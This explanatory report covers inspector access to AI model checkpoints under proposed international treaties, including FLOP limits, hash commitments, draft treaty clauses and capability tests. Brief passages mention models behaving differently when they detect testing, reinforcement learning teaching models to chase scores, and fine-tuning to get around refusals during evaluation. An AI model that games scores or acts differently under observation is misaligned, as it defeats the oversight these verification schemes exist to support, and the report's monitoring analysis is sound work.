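# Access to model checkpoints for international monitoring of AI training runs

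## Training runs, checkpoints and the two questions an inspector must answer

Developers create AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude through training runs, computations that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Several proposed international agreements on AI would limit the size of these runs or attach conditions to them, and would send inspectors to check that states and companies comply. Among other things, the inspectors would ask for checkpoints, the copies of the model that the developer saves during the run and at the end.

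This kind of checking belongs to a young field called AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability to attest to claims about how an AI system is developed and used, without compromising the system's security or its owner's secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identify, but warn that many of the devices involved have not yet been built or stress-tested.

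### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are adjustable numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless, and training adjusts the weights to improve them.

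Training proceeds in steps, and a large run takes thousands or millions of them. In each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text from the data, which engineers call the forward pass. It then compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and condenses the errors into one number, the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss of the batch is the average over its tokens. The backward pass then computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little. These slopes make up the gradient. Finally, in the parameter update, the program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which compares cryptographic proof systems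 for AI, treats the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update together as the unit that a proof of training has to cover.

The simplest update subtracts from each weight its gradient g, multiplied by a small step size η. Large runs generally use something more refined. A common choice, the Adam algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). With typical settings, and leaving out some small corrections, a step looks like this:

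m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²
w ← w − η · m / √v

The algorithm takes larger steps for a weight whose gradient stays in the same direction than for one whose gradient fluctuates. The numbers m and v are the optimizer state. The finished model doesn't use them, but the algorithm cannot reproduce its next step without them.

Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so the weights at any moment are the nearly deterministic result of the settings, the random seed and the sequence of data up to that point. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential design for monitoring training, makes use of this property. The process is not fully deterministic because small differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its arithmetic can make two repetitions of a run drift apart.

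### The size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation puts it at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes slopes both for the weights and for the intermediate values between the model's layers. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ FLOP. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Shavit lists. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for these the rule counts only the active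 weights.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't take much chip time. Shavit puts the speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate the 70-billion-parameter run takes about 11,600 chip-days, so a thousand H100s would finish it in 12 days at full speed or, more realistically, in a little over three weeks at half speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would still set the threshold for prohibited runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, below its estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Leading developers work at a larger scale, though perhaps not as large as outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to company figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

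Published totals of this kind are defined narrowly. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, uses "training compute" to mean only the compute for a model's final run, not for the experiments before it. An agreement that used the same term would have to specify whether those experiments count.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. If the developer wants to resume training from that moment, the checkpoint also holds the optimizer state, the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. For a large model, this comes to terabytes.

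Developers save checkpoints for reasons unrelated to inspection. In a cluster of thousands of chips, some part eventually fails, and because the chips work in lockstep, one failure can stop the whole run. Restarting from a recent checkpoint means losing hours of work instead of weeks. Engineers also return to an earlier checkpoint when the training loss suddenly climbs, then try again with different settings or data. Because the last checkpoint is not always the best, the team can test several and pick one to release or train further.

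The kind of copy a developer hands over determines what an inspector can check. The weights are enough to run the model and test its abilities, given the code that defines its structure. The inspector also needs the rest of the saved training state to repeat the next stretch of training and see whether it produces the result the developer claims. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by someone else, therefore requires the trainer to save the trainable parameters at regular intervals, along with any optimizer state needed for a replay.

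### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The process described so far, learning to predict the next token across a huge body of text, is called pre-training. It produces a model with broad abilities that it does not yet use reliably for any particular purpose. Post-training shapes these abilities. One form of post-training, fine-tuning, repeats the same kind of training step on smaller and more carefully chosen data.

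In reinforcement learning, the model receives a task, such as a programming problem, and generates several attempts at it. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, for example by running each program against a set of tests. An update then makes the choices in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

This second stage can change a model profoundly, but the usual measure of pre-training, the loss on text held back from training, does not capture the change. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss describes the raw pre-trained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Inspectors who stopped watching when pre-training ended would miss that part. It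 is also not always obvious when pre-training has ended, because progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases, as OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges.

Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It consists only of forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token and leave the weights unchanged. Generating attempts in reinforcement learning is, by itself, also inference. Long stretches of a reinforcement-learning run therefore consist of the same computation as an ordinary chatbot service, and they count as training because updates to the weights follow. Monitoring under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose begins by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and reinforcement learning makes this harder to determine.

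An inspector also cannot identify the activity from the hardware alone. All of these activities consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip will multiply whatever tables its program supplies. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing unrelated work, and concluded that some chips would have to stay outside the monitoring until somebody found one. Permitted and forbidden training runs are even more alike, since they may differ only in code and data.

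Network traffic can help show whether chips are training a model or running one. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients constantly, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests restricting the connections between a group of, say, 128 chips and the outside, so that the group could still serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Without such a restriction, an inspector who counts the chips in a building learns how much training could take place there, but little about how much is actually taking place.

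### Operator, verifier and commitment

An inspection involves an operator, which runs the chips and makes claims about what they have done, and a verifier, which checks those claims. Technical papers usually call the operator the prover. The verifier may be a rival state or an international agency. Shavit assumes that the operator may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore cannot rely on good faith, but a reasonable chance of exposure may be enough to deter violations. The operator's weights, data and code are valuable secrets, and it fears that a verifier able to copy them might be a competitor.

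Much of the technical work therefore uses hash functions, which let the operator commit to its records without revealing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, often only 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same one. If the operator hands over the hash of a checkpoint today, it commits to that exact file, and the verifier learns nothing useful about the weights. If the verifier demands the checkpoint next year, perhaps inside a secure facility, it can compute the hash again and check whether the file is the same.

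A commitment is more useful when it covers a whole training transcript, the record of code, settings, data order and checkpoints that lets others repeat parts of the run. In OVIG, the trainer commits to the course of the run before a random draw decides which parts the checkers will repeat. The trainer cannot alter those parts afterwards because the hashes would no longer match. *Training Witnesses* (2026) applies the same idea to a single checkpoint. Its procedure recomputes the checkpoint's commitment, looks for it in the record of the run and compares sampled values, and rejects the checkpoint if any step fails.

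A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but an operator can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. Someone still has to test whether the recorded computation leads to the recorded result. A commitment also covers only the records the operator includes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes placing devices on a data centre's cables to hash everything that enters or leaves, so that the operator does not choose what is covered.

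### The two questions

The verifier must determine whether the declared run is what the operator says it is, and whether any other training is going on.

Baker and colleagues divide each question into two parts. To answer the first, a verifier has to establish that the declared model came from the declared code and data, and that it has the properties the rules require, such as a size below a limit or acceptable results on a safety test. To answer the second, the verifier has to account for the use of every known data centre and satisfy itself that there are no hidden ones.

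Checkpoints are good evidence on the first question. If the operator commits to a series of them as the run proceeds, they tie the final model to a particular training history, which a verifier can test by repeating samples of it. They are nearly useless on the second question. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s declares the 70-billion-parameter run from above and delivers a complete set of genuine checkpoints. Its chips provide three million chip-days in a month, and the declared run, at half speed, uses about 23,000 of them, or less than one per cent. The checkpoints do not show how the operator used the remaining chip-days.

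A gap of this kind can arise without any cheating. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on computing for research and development. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent. Even so, an honest laboratory would have to explain a great deal of computing beyond its final runs, much of it training of some kind.

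Scher and Thiergart describe the natural response, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Checkpoints help a little with the second question here, because each declared run that passes the check reduces the unexplained hours. But the verifier must know how many hours to subtract, and an operator hiding a forbidden run has a reason to overstate them. The weights alone cannot show the correct number, because they do not record how many operations produced them.

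## What proposed agreements would let inspectors see and demand

The clearest rules on checkpoint access are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty has two versions. One is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other, by Scher and colleagues, has notes on the reasons for each article. The wording on training is largely the same in both, but the annotated version is stricter in several places.

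### MIRI's limits on training

Under Article IV, states would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance notice and approval, and an international agency could monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither notice nor approval. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP, the lower limit. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit.

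Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, aimed at models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have put the weights of many such models on the internet, so a treaty could no longer stop people from using them, but it could limit how much people change them. The definitions don't specify whether several rounds of post-training on the same model count as one run.

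Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. They keep the upper limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The lower limit fits with their rule allowing groups of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Unmonitored chips could therefore do some training that should have been reported, but would be a very slow way to train a prohibited model.

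### Code, data and checkpoints

Before a run in the monitored range begins, the state must give the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It must also let agency staff see the training data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. This data can include health records, trade secrets and classified material. If the staff don't get sufficient access, the agency may refuse the run. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and the developer reports each one when it happens.

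The two versions differ on who approves a run and who learns about it:

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agency decides. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Training methods | No approved list | Only techniques on an approved list |
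| Information on declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the US and China |
| Exceptions to the limits | Two-thirds vote of the governing council | The technical body decides, and any council member can veto |

An overworked agency could let a run through by default under the website's rule. Under the annotated version, either rival could obstruct the other by holding up its runs, since the article sets no deadline. The approved list keeps methods simple to check and also helps detect research into better training algorithms, which the agreement restricts. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of such research.

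The two versions have almost identical wording on checkpoints. The agency may monitor a run, and the state must provide checkpoints on request, including the final trained model. According to a bracketed note, an annex would have to describe the initial details of this monitoring, but neither version includes one.

Neither text defines a checkpoint, so a state could comply by handing over only the weights, without the data needed to re-run the training. Article IV also does not require saving checkpoints at set intervals or committing to their hashes as the run proceeds. An agency that asks in week six for a checkpoint from week two can therefore receive only what the operator happened to keep, and has no independent way to tell whether it is genuine.

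The annotated version bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the training facility, yet it requires the state to provide checkpoints to the Coalition Technical Body, as that version calls the agency. The rules are compatible if the body examines the copies on site or if the state delivers them itself. The annex would have to specify which.

### Testing the models and acting on the results

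Under Article XIII of the text on If Anyone Builds It, agency officials would test models at the agency's own facilities or in monitored data centres. Other states might learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results. They would not get access to a model they had not trained unless its owner agreed. The agency's head could disclose more, even to the public, if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

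Scher and colleagues keep these protections but weaken them elsewhere. Under their Article X, the technical body passes all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a checkpoint counts as information, this contradicts the promise that states will not obtain each other's models. Developers would surely want this settled before handing over any weights.

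The tests are mainly meant to show whether the thresholds still make sense. Inspectors would look for dangerous abilities in particular fields and for unexpected behaviour, and might check whether the training data prepares a model for tasks such as automating AI research. If monitoring points to worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause to one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. Neither version lists the abilities that would justify such an order.

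In the annotated version, a pause order might not survive a political dispute. At first, the United States and China are the only members of the council that oversees the technical body, and each can veto the body's decisions. Article IV makes no exception for pauses, so each government could apparently cancel an order against its own companies. A rival's inspector has more power before a run begins, because the inspector can refuse to sign.

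A state that discovers a training run that exceeds the limits must report and halt it. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, states may sabotage the project or attack the data centre.

Article VII of Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would also require states to accept continuous checks at declared data centres. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared computations. If these methods did not give the technical body enough assurance that the chips were free of prohibited work, the operator would have to switch them off, even if inspectors had found no violation. The operator would therefore bear the consequences of any remaining doubt, unlike with a checkpoint request, where the inspector has to know what to ask for.

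### Plan A: a pause, then training in the open

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a different course, called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace nearly all existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. He estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years away. At first, the chips would only run existing models. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls this stage a temporary worldwide pause on new training runs, probably enforced by checks that the chips run only inference.

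Training resumes after long negotiations, under a regime called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. They continue to train and sell AI, but inside monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling for a time, at about the level of the most capable human experts.

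According to the summary, the weights would remain closed throughout because a hidden project could use published weights to catch up, and because anyone who has the weights can easily remove a model's safeguards. Alexander says the data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. A rival would therefore learn a great deal about how a company trains its models without obtaining the models. This is almost the reverse of a system in which inspectors collect checkpoints and the methods stay secret.

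If one side dislikes research it sees the other doing, the two governments would discuss it and might agree to ban it. As a drastic safeguard against the deal collapsing, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. The plan assumes that each country would destroy its chips before letting the other take them.

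### Daley's agreement: warning without a cap

Mark Daley's much more modest reference case, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Such a run would be illegal if its operator failed to declare it or refused monitoring, but the agreement would not limit the size of declared runs. The advance warning would keep a sudden leap by one side from forcing the other into a costly emergency response.

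National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce records that reveal tampering. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the figures suggested a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, an inspection on terms that let the host shield unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

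In this design the secretariat collects records, and the weights stay with the developer. That suits an agreement that sets no cap and doesn't test models' abilities, since a dangerous model would not in itself be a violation. Inspectors might still want to see a checkpoint, perhaps during managed access, to confirm that a declared run was genuine. Daley warns that even modest observation can reveal strategic secrets, and asks for channels that let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it still conjecture whether such channels would withstand a determined state.

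### Should inspectors check only inference, or training too?

An agreement can ban new training for a time and check only that chips run existing models, or it can allow some training and check that too. Plan A would start with the first option and then move to the second, while MIRI's draft would allow medium-sized training runs from the start.

Checking inference is an attractive starting point because the inspected party has less to reveal. The operator can register the permitted models in advance, and the verifier can test whether a sample of the outputs came from them without seeing training code or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists how computing is divided between training and inference among the things that verifiers could check now or in the near future. Scher and colleagues would also let the agency slow the connections between chips, which obstructs training far more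 than inference.

Several groups are designing equipment for this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network devices that capture evidence of what the chips did. The verifier then examines random samples in a facility cut off from outside networks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that strong enough versions of such measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to get around them, unless AI sped up the research.

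The weak point is the boundary between training and inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and text that a permitted model generates on monitored chips can later be used for training elsewhere. A verifier who only looked for training on the monitored chips would miss this. The verifier would also have to limit what data leaves those chips, or find the chips where the training happens.

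Inference can also be dangerous in itself, because an AI system that carries out AI research is doing inference. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is already dated. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much it will speed up AI development. A ban on training would still hinder this research, because human and AI researchers need training runs to test many of their ideas, but AI systems could keep accumulating ideas while running on chips that pass every inspection.

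How long a pause can last is also disputed. MIRI wants a halt that could continue for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make a superintelligent system safe. Plan A, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, holds that even a well-run permanent pause would plausibly collapse within about a decade, while hidden projects kept working. It favors using the time to train somewhat stronger models under supervision and put them to work on safety. It concedes that a complete pause looks better if the agreement is stable and stronger models add more danger than help. Scher and colleagues doubt that such models would solve the safety problem, or that anyone could rely on them while they worked on it.

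The checkpoints inspectors need depend on whether an agreement pauses training or allows it. During a pause, inspectors who check only inference need a reliable record of the models that existed when it began, so that they can recognise new ones. Once training is allowed, models change from day to day, and inspectors need copies from during each run as well as from the end. Inference checks are the more realistic first step, but if a treaty lets training resume before inspections of training work, inspectors would have to take much of the operator's account on trust.

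### The political position in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter's aim, as quoted by Reece (2026), is to give society "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. An agreement like MIRI's, with a fixed ceiling on training, would go much further.

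Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. An intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also caused new alarm. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own internal testing.

OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believes that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to control its pace. Anthropic's Amodei signed, but only 9.8 per cent of the company's employees had done so by the evening of publication, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. The share was 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff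 totals came from LinkedIn.

American lawmakers have so far pursued similar aims through appeals to companies and bills on reporting. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories, not foreign governments, to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). Fist and colleagues describe several transparency bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would extend reporting to some models that a company uses only internally. These bills would give officials more information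 about AI development, but would not require developers to hand over weights.

Fist and colleagues work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours a conditional version of pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would steer its computing and staff towards safer work or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, but they want verification technology developed faster so that governments that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one.

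Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing, the two governments whose consent matters most, was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. The Plan A team is not much more hopeful about its own proposal. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that team members individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change on which everything else depends.

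The United States and China may also want different things from an agreement. Alexander argues that a verified slowdown could appeal to China because it is currently behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The same reasoning makes the United States harder to persuade. Daley sees this problem even with an agreement that only provides warning, because a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to let its rival watch.

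## What training progress and checkpoints reveal about a model

MIRI's draft would let an agency monitor a permitted run and pause it over worrying results, but it does not specify which results inspectors should examine. During a run, they could track compute use and training loss, query a checkpoint, or experiment directly on its weights. Compute and loss are easy to track but reveal little about particular abilities. Tests reveal more, but thorough ones take weeks, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

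### Compute as a proxy for ability

Without seeing any weights, inspectors can estimate the FLOP used so far from the number of chips and the hours they ran, then compare the estimate with the declared total. When one developer trains a series of models by the same method, more computation usually yields a more capable model. This relationship is much weaker across developers and years, because better algorithms and data achieve the same result with less computation.

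*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, in about 15 months an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴, MIRI's upper limit. About two and a half years after that, it would take 10²², the level below which nobody would have to report the run. MIRI's restrictions on algorithmic research should slow this down, but they would have to work very well to keep a fixed limit meaningful for decades.

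Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pre-training loss a much better guide to a model's abilities than total training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, adds the prediction that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York law both use that figure to define frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on this threshold alone. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although it expects the change to affect it more than most other developers.

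*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, drew a gloomier conclusion for international agreements. Plan A would publish training algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the largest may well have used more compute.

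FLOP thresholds still have advantages that tests of a model lack. An operator can calculate the total before training starts, which is why MIRI's draft limits computation rather than abilities. Computation also takes up chips, power and time, and poor test results cannot hide it. Large runs still need large sites. At half the H100's peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 25,000 H100s for three months, and 10²⁵ would occupy 2,500 for the same period. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data all use it.

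It therefore makes sense to use FLOP to decide which runs to inspect, and checkpoints to find out what those runs have produced. The FLOP thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improve, and tests on checkpoints would provide evidence of how far to lower them.

### Loss and perplexity

A loss curve plots the loss against training steps. It normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. A sudden change of slope can come from new data, a different step size or a fault, so it gives inspectors something specific to ask about. Developers often convert the loss on held-back text to perplexity:

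perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In a November 2026 post, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7 if the company used natural logarithms), and GPT-4's was about 0.91. The models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post, argues that new abilities emerge as the loss falls, but that nobody can predict which will appear at which level. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models.

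The recent pace leaves little time for that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. If the new pace held, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

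The sharp acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used chips that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Under either explanation, the acceleration could not have been predicted from the earlier trend. At 0.022 a year, moving from GPT-4's level to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken almost seven years, but OpenAI made nearly all of that gain in 2026.

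Published losses from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic gives 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, but that doesn't make Fable three times as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, scores depend on the dataset and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Inspectors who held checkpoints from both companies could run them on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters, C, instead of the number of tokens:

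loss per character = −(1/C) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. This removes most of the tokenizer's effect, though a model trained on more text of the same kind would still have an advantage.

Kaplan's main objection to a limit based on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The post compares losses with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score:

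| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also expects a limit to distort the measure. Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because no customer pays for a low loss. To look weaker on capability tests, a developer must sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to detect that lie. A limit on pre-training would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a flawed scoring procedure can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

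These are good reasons not to base a treaty limit on loss. Loss is still useful as an early warning because inspectors can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and without designing a test for every ability.

### What deeper access adds

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify outside testing by access to the model, information about it and the time available. From these they build three access levels, which they relate to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

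| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune on chosen data | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: also see and change all internal activity, and fine-tune towards any objective | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

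The taxonomy lists checkpoints under black-box access because testers can query versions from various points in training without receiving the files. It also lists "helpful-only" models there, which have not learned to refuse harmful requests. Black-box tests can find a dangerous ability but are bad at ruling one out, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and a refusal hides what the model could have done.

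Inspectors can get around a model's refusals by fine-tuning a copy of it on examples of the task and checking whether the ability appears. A little training can bring out something the model has already learned, but is unlikely to teach it a complex skill from nothing. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one day of computation on a single H100 at half its peak speed, although the model needs several chips to fit in memory.

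With white-box access, inspectors can also read activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers have found patterns in them that correspond to lying or honesty. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which changing activations or weights exposed dangerous abilities that prompting alone had missed. They judge white-box tests the most accurate, but also the most likely to let a tester reconstruct parts of the model. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and having testers work through an interface.

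Information about the model helps testers interpret their results. Knowing what share of the training data concerns dangerous subjects, for example, helps them decide where to look. Such information is also contentious. METR recently investigated from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. If inspectors could show their governments only their conclusions, a rival government would have to take those conclusions on trust.

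### Why a checkpoint understates the finished model

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training is weaker than the system the developer will eventually use. Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss. Post-training can add much more. In the table above, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. This gap is more than three times the lead of Anthropic's best unreleased model over Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The developer then gives the model tools and software that lets it work through long tasks. This software can change performance considerably even when the weights stay the same.

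An inspector can narrow the gap by finishing a copy of the checkpoint early, which means training it briefly with a shrinking step size, fine-tuning it to follow instructions and testing it with good tools. If the developer has a post-training procedure from its previous model, inspectors could ask the developer to run a shortened version on the copy. The result would still be a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because nobody could repeat full-scale post-training for every checkpoint. Anthropic, for example, runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments.

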